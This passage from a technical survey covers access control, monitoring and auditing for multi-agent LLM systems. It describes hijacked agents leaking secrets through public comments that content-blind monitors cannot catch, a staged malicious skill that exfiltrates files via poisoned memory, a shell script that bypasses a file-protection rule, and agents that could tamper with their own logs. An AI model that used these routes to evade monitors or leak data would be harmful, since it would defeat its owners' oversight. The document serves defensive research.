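DelegateGuard did no better than a simple allowlist at preventing leaks. Its advantage is in the last column, and comes from tracking which agent holds which grant and whether that grant is still active. The output monitor leaked nothing but was nearly useless for work, because it also blocked most messages that were supposed to contain confidential text.

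In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could revise their plans after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without a defence and in 9 with DelegateGuard. All 9 were in the code-review workflow, as were the 3 leaks in the table.

### Why some leaks are unavoidable

In that workflow, an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment in a public repository. Posting is part of the agent's job and anyone can read the comment, so a hijacked agent can put the details of the flaw in it.

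Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent this. Their Proposition 1 concerns any monitor whose decision M depends on the holder h, purpose p, operation o, data labels L, destination s and the chain of grants c, but not on what the message contains or how long it is. Take a destination that the grant authorises and that outsiders can observe. The monitor allows some harmless message x there, so

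M(h, p, o, L, s, c) = allow

If a message containing the secret replaces x and everything else stays the same, the decision is also the same, because neither message is an input to M. An outsider then reads the secret.

More precise grants would not fix this, because the result holds for every grant that includes such a destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated the attacks on three other workflows with public destinations, and 36 of 84 got through. When they treated every legitimate destination as private, none did. An owner can therefore remove public destinations from a grant where the task allows it, and add a content check where the task needs them. The output monitor shows how hard it is to check content, even though it only had to recognise a known marker. A secret the model had paraphrased would presumably be harder to catch.

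### Who decides what a subtask needs

Every system described here enforces a policy that someone else must write. As Surapani and colleagues observe, a user who types "triage these tickets" states a goal. A machine cannot check an action against that goal until someone turns the goal into permitted operations, recipients and limits. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from a US government cybersecurity centre, lists as an open question how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

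Granting too much or too little authority can cause serious problems. DelegateGuard takes its first grant from templates, and Tran-Truong and colleagues tried eleven versions of that step. One extra outside address, added for convenience, let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. Leaving out the permission to transmit blocked all 45 legitimate actions. Suresh and Gao's analysis program for AgentCap found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain, because two of the policy's rules conflicted.

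Having a model write the policy for each task would save labour, but so far it seems to make agents less useful. In Suresh and Gao's comparison, GPT-4o completed 68.04 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks when it used Progent, an earlier system, with model-written policies, and 78.35 per cent when it used AgentCap. The generated policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. When Muruaga gave Progent hand-written policies, agents using it completed about as many tasks under attack as agents using Muruaga's own system.

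### When a task needs more

Suppose the hotel chain has no rooms left and the hotel agent finds a room through a booking site that is not in its grant. The travel agent can't authorize the site because its own grant doesn't include it either, so the request has to go back to the user. The rule that blocked `deals.example` also blocks this site, and the program applying it has no information about which of the two the user would have wanted.

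MCP's July 2026 revision includes step-up authorisation, a procedure for limiting authority at one step of a delegation chain. An agent starts with a narrow scope and asks for a wider one when a server reports that its scope is insufficient. Surapani and colleagues note that the procedure governs only the connection between an agent's application and a server, so it does not carry a request up through several agents.

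In Muruaga's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo's attacked tasks, refusing every action that needed approval reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points. Simulating a person who could approve such actions cut the loss to 8.6 points. Real users, unlike simulated ones, can tire of approving requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised the same risk of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving agents narrow tokens for low-risk reading, having the server check medium-risk operations, and asking the user again only for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This seems sensible,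 though someone still has to sort the actions by risk.

### Agent identity standards in late 2026

The parts are in use, but no adopted standard yet combines them for a chain of agents. Token exchange is a published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). OAuth 2.1, which MCP's authorisation is based on, was still a draft in August 2026. SPIFFE is established, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the specification for using it to identify programs to OAuth servers is also a draft.

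*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest proposal for agents, treats them as programs with delegated authority. In mid-August, Surapani and colleagues recorded it as an individual submission that no working group had adopted. By 9 September, the IETF's workload identity group had adopted it. The group will now work on the text, which may still change a great deal.

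In October, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). They call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and a separate identity for each agent. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and that a practice guide will follow. Companies can start before it appears, since NIST says that narrowly scoped tokens valid for only one service are possible today.

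How to identify sub-agents remains unsettled. At the IETF's San Francisco meeting late in the year, participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent has just created, and warns that records of a delegation chain could let services link a person's activities. A hotel needs proof that an agent may book a room, but it often doesn't need the name of every party that passed the request along.

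The gap is widest between organisations. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a World Bank assessment from November. The assessment rated government systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but the ability to confirm that an action falls within an agent's authority was still "to be built". Amazon recently blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, an opinion piece, attributes the dispute to the lack of an adopted protocol for agent identity between companies. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a snippet of text in their web requests. Muse does not send this text, and any other program could copy it.

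## Reconstructing the list from code and from run records

A narrow grant can stop the map agent from spending the user's money, but it doesn't give the owner a list of the packages and services the run used. If researchers later find a flaw in one of those packages, the owner has to rebuild the list from the agent's code or from records of its runs. Static analysis examines the code without running it and lists what the agent could call, while a run record logs what the agent did call.

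Let R̂ be the list that static analysis produces, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the dependencies that the agent used in k recorded runs. If the analysis misses nothing and the records are complete,

U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₖ ⊆ R ⊆ R̂

where R is everything the agent can reach. The records list too little, because the next run may call something new, and the analysis lists too much, because it includes calls that the agent will never make.

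*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains why a careful analysis lists too much by design. The analyser runs the program on summaries of values instead of real values. If a script opens whichever file the user names, the analyser replaces the name with "any text" and reports that the script may open any file, even if users only ever ask for one. If it can't summarise some code, it reports that anything could happen. It may list effects that never occur, but it won't miss one that can. For an agent with a shell, it would report "any program", which is no more useful to an owner than the entry `bash` in a tool list.

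Many practical tools don't offer this guarantee. Vangala and Malik point out that tools such as pipreqs, which infers a Python project's packages from its source code, miss packages that load dynamically or only under certain conditions. A list from such a tool can omit these packages and also include ones the project doesn't need.

### A graph of what an agent program permits

Ordinary static analysis follows calls between functions, but many links in an agent program are not function calls. For example, `handoffs=[...]` in an agent's definition lets the model pass control to a second agent, even though no line of the program calls that agent. Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow to recover such links and published it in July 2026.

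AgentFlow turns source code into an agent dependency graph. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory, and control policies such as approval rules. Component edges connect an agent to its parts. Control edges show where execution can go next, and data edges show where information can travel.

Wang and colleagues show the graph for their program, which has a research agent and an operations agent. The user asks it to search for recent updates and send a message to a colleague.

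| Edges | In the example |
|---|---|
| Component | Research agent with search tool and shared memory; operations agent with email tool; approval rule with email tool |
| Control | Research agent → search tool; research agent → operations agent; operations agent → approval rule → email tool |
| Data | Search tool → research agent; research agent → operations agent; operations agent → email tool |

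The data edges lead from the search tool to the email tool in three steps, so a sentence on a web page could change what the email contains. The approval rule is the only check on that path. AgentFlow can't determine whether the model will search, hand over or send anything, so the graph contains every path the program permits.

AgentFlow builds the graph in four steps:

1. It looks for the pieces of code that define agents, tools, handoffs and so on. It recognises 143 such constructs from five agent frameworks.
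2. It traces each name back to its definition. The name `send_email` in the operations agent's tool list leads to an MCP server, that server's address and the approval rule.
3. It turns the results into simple facts, such as "the operations agent may call the email tool".
4. It connects the facts about each agent, and then connects the agents with each other. If one agent writes to a memory that another agent reads, it adds a data path between them.

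A user can then query the graph. For an inventory, AgentFlow collects everything that component edges connect to each agent. To find risky paths, it looks for a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c such that data can travel from p to a, execution can pass from a to c, and text from a can enter the arguments of c.

### How accurate the graph is

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools on 60 programs, 20 from each of three frameworks.

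| Tool | Programs analysed | Median nodes | Median edges | Agents found in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 | 738 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 | 284 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 | 149 |

These figures measure how much each tool found, so a tool that reported nonexistent nodes would also score well. They still show that the older tools recover few of the connections between an agent's parts.

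In a comparison on 100 programs, Trusera's AI-BOM listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents, tools or links between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 entries and 1,008 links. Trusera's longer list is probably better for finding a flawed package, but finding out which agent can send email requires the links. AgentFlow also doesn't analyse the code inside a tool, so identifying the packages a tool depends on requires another method, such as the analyser that Jia and colleagues built for skills.

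The accuracy check came from a larger test, in which Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub. They found 238 (4.4 per cent) with at least one path from a prompt to a sensitive tool. The tool could send something outside the program in 129 of these programs, access files in 74, query databases in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some programs had more than one kind of sensitive tool.

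Two of the researchers then inspected 100 of AgentFlow's reports by hand and judged 73 of them to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed, but AgentFlow had overestimated how dangerous the tool at its end was. For example, some tools could only read from a database. So 98 of the 100 reports identified a path that the program did contain, which is what matters for a list of dependencies.

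The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. Most of the misses involved tools that the program attached while it ran or that the developer had wrapped in custom code. The rate of nine in 100 applies only to unreported agents, so it isn't the share of all risky paths that AgentFlow misses. These misses show that R̂ left out part of R in real programs.

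### Where there is little code to analyse

AgentFlow covers Python programs built with one of the five frameworks. Wang and colleagues exclude general agent products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents that people build without writing code. This limit is sensible because the source of a general product mostly defines a loop that can use almost anything, and the user adds servers and skills later. But these products have some of the most open-ended dependencies, so the method works best on agents whose dependencies were already easier to list. Even in the example program, the code contains the address of the email server but not the tools that the server will offer later.

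For general products, an analyst can at least read the skills that users install. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, studied 6,309 skills from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. A model read every file in each skill, and the researchers then ran the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded processes, tool calls and network activity. Unlike earlier studies, theirs did not choose which skills to run by how suspicious they looked.

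Half of the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31 per cent that they could send data over the network, and 13 per cent that they could access credentials. Authors can list tools that a skill may use without asking permission, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable metadata listed any. Of those 770, 59 per cent had lists that covered less than their files could do. The figure was 88 per cent on ClawHub and 31 per cent on the other marketplace.

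Pandey and colleagues found materially different things by reading a skill than by running it, so neither method can replace the other. Their estimates of what skills can do come from a model's judgement, and they have not released the instructions they gave it, so other researchers can't repeat the work exactly. Their sample left out the most popular skills and the unused ones.

A skill's files alone don't determine what an agent may do with it, because harnesses treat the same declaration differently. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, found that the `allowed-tools` field pre-approves tools in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In their test of LangChain's Deep Agents harness, the field appeared in the prompt but changed no permissions. They also set a rule that denied changes to a protected file. The rule stopped the file-editing tool, but a script that the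 agent ran through the shell changed the file anyway. Requiring approval for every shell call closed that route. To work out R for this agent, an analyst therefore has to examine the skill, the harness and its settings together.

### What a run record contains

A run record typically contains the user's request, each tool call and its result, the documents that the agent retrieved, what it read from and wrote to memory, its messages to other agents and its answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links between these items that show what influenced a step from links that show what evidence supports a conclusion. If the travel agent reads a false note in its memory and books the wrong hotel, the note caused the booking but isn't evidence for any conclusion. A list of dependencies needs the links that show influence, because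 a system that records only the sources supporting an answer would leave the note out.

Developers can collect records without rewriting the agent. *AgentTether* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed runs, replaces the functions that send requests to the model with versions that also log the full request and response. It groups the log into units, each containing what the agent observed, its written reasoning, its action and the result.

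These logs cover what passes between the model and its tools, but not what happens inside a tool. For the trip to Lisbon, such a log would contain the call to the fare tool and the prices that came back, but not the two packages the tool loaded or the airline data service it queried. To find the packages, the owner would need a tracer like the one Vangala and Malik used. To find the service, the owner would need a log of network connections from the computer that runs the tool.

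### Agent-BOM and the weather skill

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, published in May, combine an inventory and a run record in one graph, which they call Agent-BOM. They define it as

B = (A, V, E, α)

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the directed edges between them, and α a function that attaches security information, such as where an item came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

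The nodes form two layers. The static layer holds what exists before a run, including the model, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer holds what arises during the run, such as goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. Edges between the layers show, for instance, that a decision selected a certain tool or that an action wrote to memory.

Li and colleagues built the graph with a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent program that can use files, memory, email and other agents. The plugin collects the static nodes from code and configuration files and most of the runtime nodes from logs. The researchers also added recording for steps that ordinary logs omit, such as assembling the full prompt.

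An audit query has four stages:

1. Entry: find a node or edge that looks wrong, such as a tool call with dangerous arguments.
2. Backward tracing: follow the edges back to find where the problem came from.
3. Forward tracing: follow the edges onwards to find what it affected.
4. Judgement: check whether the path meets the conditions of a rule, for example that the source was untrusted and that the action had a real effect.

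In one of their four test cases, a skill with the stated purpose of looking up the weather also read private files, sent their contents to an outside address and deleted local data. The researchers installed the skill themselves and edited the agent's long-term memory so that the agent would call it at the start of a session.

The first query began at the skill in the static layer, where its code did not match its description. Tracing backwards showed that an ordinary weather request had led the agent to use it. The second query began at a tool call that ran a script from the weather skill. Tracing forwards showed that the script had read sensitive configuration data and sent it out. An inventory alone would have listed the skill without showing whether the agent ever ran it, and an auditor with only a log might have seen the script and a network connection but would still have had to work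 out which skill they came from.

The four cases together cover all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. They show that the graph can represent quite different attacks and that the rules can find an attack when the graph contains the evidence. Four cases are too few to show how often the method works, since a method that failed on half of all attacks would still catch all four in a random sample about one time in 16. These four were also not random, because Li and colleagues staged the attacks and wrote the rules. They used only one model, GPT-5, and report no false-alarm rate for ordinary runs.

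The graph is also only as complete as its records. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the recording system, and they note that the graph will have missing paths if a framework's logs are coarse. The reasoning nodes need particular caution because they contain the model's own account of its decision, which may not give the real cause.

### Which skills took part in a run

An owner may need to know only which skills a run used. For this purpose, Xia and colleagues propose an inventory called the runtime skill bill of materials. For each run, it would record the identity, source and version of every relevant skill, any permission decisions, and which skills loaded or depended on others. It would also record whether the harness showed each skill to the model and whether the agent selected, activated or excluded it. Skills that the agent never activated belong in the record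 because their descriptions can still affect what the model chooses.

The harness could write this inventory during the run, or somebody could assemble it afterwards from logs that share identifiers. Assembling it afterwards takes less work up front but fails if an identifier is missing. Xia and colleagues warn that an incomplete record can create false assurance.

They have not built the full inventory. In October 2026 they checked the documentation and code of eight agent systems for the records it would need. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI could link a skill to the permission decisions and tool results that followed, though Claude Code and Codex needed suitable settings. The other five, including OpenClaw and Microsoft's agent framework, could do so only in part. The event logs of Claude Code and Codex identified the skill but not its revision, while Copilot CLI kept the skill text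 it loaded. Many public skills share names, so a name in the log may not be enough to identify the skill.

Even a complete inventory would not show whether an agent followed the instructions it loaded. In an example from Anthropic that Xia and colleagues discuss, Claude opens a PDF skill's main instructions and then a second file about forms. The log shows only that Claude loaded both files.

### Which packages a job loaded

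*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, published in March 2026 by Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, describes a system that records packages as a program loads them. The system monitors data-analysis jobs in secure research environments, such as a statistical model run on confidential records. Despite the paper's title, it does not monitor LLM agents. Three software modules do the monitoring by fixed rules. Two are named MCP and A2A but are unrelated to the protocols with those names.

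The system takes an inventory when the job's container starts, another after the package manager has chosen versions, and a third just before the job writes its output. In between, it watches which modules the program imports. It merges the results, so a package that loads halfway through a job still gets an entry with its name, version, hash and licence. It then ties the inventory to the job with a single hash:

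H(session) = SHA256(inventory + output + script + configuration)

To measure completeness, Radanliev and colleagues define a capture rate,

capture rate = |B ∩ T| / |T|

where B is the set of packages in the inventory and T the set that the job really loaded. They obtain T by recording imports and shared libraries, which is also how the system itself watches the job. A package that loads without triggering either record would be missing from both sets, and the capture rate wouldn't reveal it.

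The main result is that 96.4 per cent of outputs were identical byte for byte when the researchers rebuilt the environment from the inventory and reran the job, compared with 72.1 per cent for ReproZip, an established tool for packaging experiments. The researchers also switched off one module at a time. Without the module that watches running jobs, the inventory omitted packages that loaded late.

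The technique should also work for tools that an agent runs locally. It would have found the fare tool's two packages if the tool ran on the owner's computer, but it would not have recorded the conference website, because reading a page loads no package. An owner would therefore also need a log of tool calls.

### Comparing the two lists

An owner who has both a static analysis and a set of run records can compare them entry by entry.

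| Where the dependency appears | Likely explanation | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and records | The agent can use it and does | Register it and pin its version |
| Analysis only | The agent could use it but hasn't yet | Remove access if no task needs it |
| Records only | The analysis missed it, or the agent reached it through a shell, browser or catalogue | Register it or close the route |

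Comparing the two lists takes some work because they often use different names. *From Component Snapshots to Lifecycle Traces* (2026) explains that as software moves from source code to a running program, tools choose versions, drop some parts and repackage others, so the entries in a source list don't naturally match the modules in memory one to one. The paper proposes following each component through all the stages instead of comparing separate snapshots.

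Dependencies that appear only in the analysis are hard to interpret, because the agent may simply not have needed them yet. If the agent uses a dependency in a fraction q of its runs, the chance that k recorded runs include it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If an agent uses a dependency once in 1,000 runs, an owner who checks ten run records has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 records for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that users keep asking for the same kinds of task. An owner who removes every dependency absent from last month's logs may therefore break a rare but legitimate task.

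Wang and colleagues suggest finding rare cases faster by using static analysis to identify possible paths to risky tools, then having an automated tester try to make the agent follow them. The test runs would target paths that ordinary use seldom reaches, though the tester could only look for paths the analysis had found.

### What records cost and reveal

Monitoring itself can be cheap. Radanliev and colleagues report about 4 per cent extra processor load and less than 300 MB of memory. Storage can cost more, because the harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. If each of n steps adds m tokens, and the log keeps every full request, it grows to

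m × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. A run of 50 steps that adds 2,000 tokens at each would take up 2.55 million tokens, compared with 100,000 if the log kept only the new text.

Having a model analyse the records is more expensive still. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares five systems that analyse collections of run records to diagnose why agents fail. An analysis cost $5 to $44 on average and took 15 to 48 minutes. Listing dependencies is simpler, since an ordinary program can extract tool names, addresses and versions from a log. It becomes harder when the agent works mainly through a shell, because someone has to work out what each command started.

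Full records also contain whatever passed through the agent, including private messages, customer files and sometimes passwords. The inventory can be sensitive too, because a list of exact versions is useful to an attacker looking for a flaw. Radanliev and colleagues therefore limit who can see it. Ordinary reviewers get a version without details such as system builds and internal network references. Security auditors get the full list, which requires two people's approval to access. Their system deletes inventories from failed or withdrawn analyses and keeps only the hashes.

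Deletion conflicts with one of the main reasons for keeping a list, which is to check whether a past run used a package later found to be malicious. Researchers can't check this from a hash of the deleted list. A reasonable compromise might be to delete the conversations early and keep the names, versions and hashes of components for longer. Web addresses would still be difficult, because they are dependencies too and can contain a person's name or search terms. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists privacy-preserving auditing as an open problem.

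A record is also weak evidence if the agent could have changed it. An agent with a shell may be able to edit a log file on the same computer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that few of the systems it reviewed reported any way to detect tampering. Radanliev and colleagues sign each part of the inventory with a key that the job can't reach, and an agent's harness could sign its records the same way.

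### Agents that the owner cannot record

None of these methods can show what happens inside another company's agent. The travel agent's log would contain only the hotel agent's address, the request and the reply, and the travel agent's owner doesn't have the hotel agent's source code to analyse. Signed delegation chains can show which agents held authority, but not which tools they used with it.

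An auditor can still test a remote agent from outside. *AgentTrace* (2026) sets out a method for identifying the model behind an agent whose internals are hidden. The auditor sends it test inputs and records the arguments of its tool calls, whether each call succeeded and what type of error came back. From all these records together, a function F picks the most likely model from a list of N known candidates:

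M̂ = F(τ₁, …, τ_Q), with M̂ ∈ {M₁, …, M_N}

where each τ is the record from one test input. The function always returns a model from the list, so an agent that ran on an unlisted model would still get one of the candidates' names. The method also requires the auditor to see the agent's tool calls, and the travel agent's owner sees only the hotel agent's final reply. Even a correct answer would identify only the model, and the room-rate service that the hotel agent queries would stay unlisted unless the hotel agent's operator chose to disclose it.

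## Registries and rules applied while the agent runs

Run records show a dependency only after the agent has used it. An owner can instead update the registration while the agent runs, so that each new component is registered and checked before its first call. This requires entries that keep their history when they change, and rules that still apply when the agent picks a tool nobody expected.

### What an agent's entry could contain

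*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry for whole agents, as npm is for JavaScript packages. Each entry consists of a manifest, evidence records and a lifecycle log.

The publisher writes the manifest, which lists the agent's identifier, capabilities, inputs and outputs, endpoint, required permissions, and dependencies in the style of an SBOM. In part of one example, a code-review agent accepts a repository and a proposed change and returns a review and a patch, and one of its constraints forbids writing directly to the main branch. The manifest includes considerably more than an A2A agent card requires.

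The registry checks the manifest against a strict schema and stores each version under its hash, so that any alteration shows.

An evidence record supports a claim about one version of the agent. For a benchmark result, it would hold the version of the test program, the settings and the hashes of the outputs, so that others can repeat the test. When the publisher releases a new version, the existing evidence stays attached to the previous version.

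The lifecycle log records when a version became active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and why. People can add entries but can't edit existing ones. A program that requests an agent from the registry should never receive a retired or revoked version.

As with a signed agent card, the hash covers only the description, so the operator can replace the program behind the web address without changing the hash. The dependency list can also include only dependencies the publisher knows about, so an agent with a shell could have a valid manifest that names none of the programs it will run.

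By early 2026 Pautsch and colleagues had described an open-source prototype, but their plan for January to March still included checking manifests at publication, lifecycle events and signature checks, so some of the design was probably unfinished. They planned to convert MCP and A2A descriptions into manifests by May and to release a complete package of schemas, tools and tests in September.

Pautsch and colleagues ran one experiment, which tested search. They used eight agents in four pairs with overlapping skills and 24 requests, each with one best answer. A search that combined shared words with similarity of meaning took 0.57 seconds and ranked the right agent first for 83.3 per cent of requests. Adding interviews, in which the system questioned the leading candidates, increased the time to 101 seconds and lowered that figure to 73.6 per cent, though the right agent was in the top three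 slightly more often. They value the interviews as a source of evidence, but they also noticed agents misrepresenting their abilities. The search used A2A agent cards, so the experiment does not show whether AgentHub's fuller manifests help.

### Binding registered tools during a run

Meta uses a similar registry in daily work. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that looks for the causes of failures in Meta's infrastructure. A lead agent plans the investigation and gives each worker agent one question. The agents may use only registered tools, skills and workflows, where a workflow sets out which checks to make and in what order. Each registry entry records the item's owner, version, origin and area of use, and whether it is enabled.

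Diviner connects a worker to one exact version of a tool when the worker needs it, rather than giving an agent the whole catalogue. It keeps a record at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What Diviner records |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | The agent searches short descriptions of registered items | The query and the candidates |
| Bind | Diviner selects an enabled version of the chosen item | The item's identifier and version |
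| Dispatch | A worker starts with one question, one skill and a few tools | The worker, the step and the tools it had |
| Update | People review and test a proposed change | The new version and the cases behind it |

Suppose a service starts rejecting requests. Diviner may select a skill for checking whether requests are compatible with the service, and give the worker only the tools for reading schemas, requests and errors. If the evidence suggests a different cause, the worker can bind another registered tool, which the other workers don't receive. Nobody predicted that the run would use that tool, but it was already registered, and the run's record shows its version. The set U from earlier still varies between runs, but G stays empty, at least for tools and skills. The record also names the service each observation came from, but not the packages inside a tool.

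Ghosh and colleagues note that a registry entry establishes an item's identity and review history, but not that the item is correct or that an agent has permission to use it. Each underlying system therefore checks permissions again for every query. Workers in Diviner cannot see tools that are known to change systems, but the second check is still necessary because not every connected tool is read-only.

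Correctness also needs separate checks. A registered tool can time out, and an agent might take the missing answer to mean that nothing is wrong. Diviner labels each result as data, a valid empty result or a type of failure, and does not accept a failure as evidence. The agent may still misread a valid answer.

When reviews of past incidents reveal a recurring gap, Diviner proposes a change to a skill, workflow, tool or other item. It reruns past cases with both the old and new versions, using the same saved responses. The item's owner then decides whether to publish the change. Ghosh and colleagues report more than 100 such cycles and about 30 proposed new skills. Quality scores for updated skills were 20 to 40 per cent higher in early use. Saved responses can't reproduce live permissions or heavy load, so a version that passes may still fail in live use.

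Diviner found the exact cause in 45 per cent of scored investigations and a useful direction in 60 per cent. Teams that used it took about 52 per cent less time to go from detecting an incident to mitigating it. This comparison was observational, so the two groups of incidents may have differed in other ways. It also covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the registry contributed.

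The arrangement suits Meta because it controls the agents, the registry and most of the services behind the tools. The travel agent's tools belong to several companies, and some come from a public catalogue.

### Admitting a new tool at first use

An agent that searches a public catalogue will find tools that its owner has never registered. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose that a privileged program outside the model admit and classify each such tool before the agent may call it. For the travel agent, admission might go like this:

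1. The program identifies the tool by recording its name, version, source and argument schema.
2. It classifies the tool by its effects, for instance whether it only reads data, changes something, spends money or sends information to outsiders.
3. It gives the tool a scope, which limits the arguments, resources and period of use. The scope has to fit within the authority that the agent already holds.
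4. It allows the call, refuses it or defers it, for example until a person decides.
5. It logs the decision and the reason before the agent continues.

| Tool found during the trip | Effects | Scope | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare tool | Reads prices; sends cities and dates to an airline data service | Cities and dates, one destination, until the booking | Allow |
| Seat-upgrade tool | Spends money | One purchase of up to €50 | Ask the user |
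| Itinerary tool with no stated effects | Unknown | None | Refuse |

The itinerary tool may be harmless, but Sharma and Shah's design refuses by default when the classification is incomplete or the rules conflict. This is safer, but owners lose some tasks or have more questions to answer.

Classification is the hardest step. A publisher may wrongly label its tool read-only, as happened with DBHub. Sharma and Shah accept that some classification will depend on models that make mistakes, but they want the rules that follow from a label to be deterministic, so that the same input always leads to the same decision. If a model wrongly labels a tool read-only, the program will apply the read-only rules to it every time. An owner could reduce the risk by running the tool with credentials that can't write.

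The agent must also be unable to bypass the program. Sharma and Shah would enforce this with the operating system and the network, for example by running each tool in a sandbox whose traffic must pass through a gateway. This matters most for an agent with a shell. The program would admit the shell once and not detect the commands run inside it, but the gateway would still detect a connection to a new address.

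Admission covers a tool only as it was on the day it was admitted. To notice later drift, an owner would still need to compare hashes or probe the tool. Sharma and Shah offer a design and criteria for evaluating it, but they do not establish how often classification would fail in practice.

### Rules for a sequence of steps

Approving tools one at a time does not address harmful combinations of permitted actions. Sharma and Shah add that such harm can build up slowly, as when an agent weakens a system's settings or leaks data a little at a time. Kaptein and colleagues argue that rules for agents should therefore take the agent's previous steps as an input.

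They start from the execution path, the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task. Each step consists of a type, an input and an output:

s = (τ, d_in, d_out)

A step can be a call to a model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. After i steps the path is Pᵢ = (s₁, …, sᵢ). The agent then proposes an action s\*, which has a type and an input but no output yet. A policy is a function

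π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent with its registered details, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. The function has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every decision.

Ordinary access control is a special case of this definition. It returns 0 if the agent may perform that type of action and 1 if it may not, and it ignores Pᵢ, Σ and the action's input. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the definition because they make some paths less likely but don't block a forbidden action if the agent proposes one.

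### Allowing a read and an email but not one after the other

One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies protects against data leaks. The organisation labels data by sensitivity, and the policy keeps track of the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. With a scale from 0 for public data to 4 for customer records, the rule is

π = (highest level read so far) / 4 if s\* sends data outside, and π = 0 otherwise

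Suppose that the organisation blocks any action with a score of 0.7 or more.

| Task | Proposed action | Highest level already read | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Email a brochure to a customer | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| B | Read customer records | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| B | Email a summary to an outside consultant | 4 | 1 | Block |
| C | Read the internal price list, level 1 | 0 | 0 | Allow |
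| C | Email a quotation to a customer | 1 | 0.25 | Allow |

The email tool and the database are both available in every task, but the policy stops the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read customer records. If the agent sends the email first, the policy allows both actions, because the email can't contain records the agent had not yet read. The policy doesn't inspect the email's text, so it also blocks harmless messages after a sensitive read. An organisation could instead ask a person to approve emails sent after a sensitive read.

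When several policies apply, the program that enforces them, called the policy engine, combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This is the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, if the policies are independent. The engine then allows the action, stops the task, or steers the agent, for instance by pausing until a person approves. An approval becomes part of the path, so a later policy can check that it happened.

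Blocking everything would prevent every violation and make the agents useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore set a goal for all of an organisation's agents together:

maximise E[Σ u] subject to E[Σ v_T] ≤ B

Here u is the usefulness of a task, v_T is the score at its last step, and B is the expected number of violating tasks the organisation will tolerate. The Σ in this formula is an ordinary sum. Using only the last step's score looks like a weakness. In task C, the quotation scores 0.25, but if the agent finishes by saving a file inside the company, the leak policy returns 0 and the earlier risk no longer counts towards the budget. Using the highest score in the task would avoid this.

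### Re-registration and cost

In this design, the registration includes the agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tool configuration, and a hash of its definition. The engine recomputes the hash at the start of each task and won't run the agent if the hash has changed. Whenever somebody revises the prompt or adds a tool, the organisation registers the agent again and retires the old version. If the operator of a remote server rewrote a tool, the hash wouldn't reveal it, because it covers only the agent's definition. The MCP registry wouldn't reveal it either, because it holds no tool definitions.

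The engine checks some policies only once per task, such as the hash and the permitted working hours. For the others, it keeps a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity level and the number of steps, and updates it after each step. Kaptein and colleagues expect these checks to add little time compared with a model's response, but they ran no experiments to measure the delay or the effectiveness. AgentCap adds negligible delay, which suggests that the delay here would be manageable, although AgentCap checks delegated permissions instead of paths.

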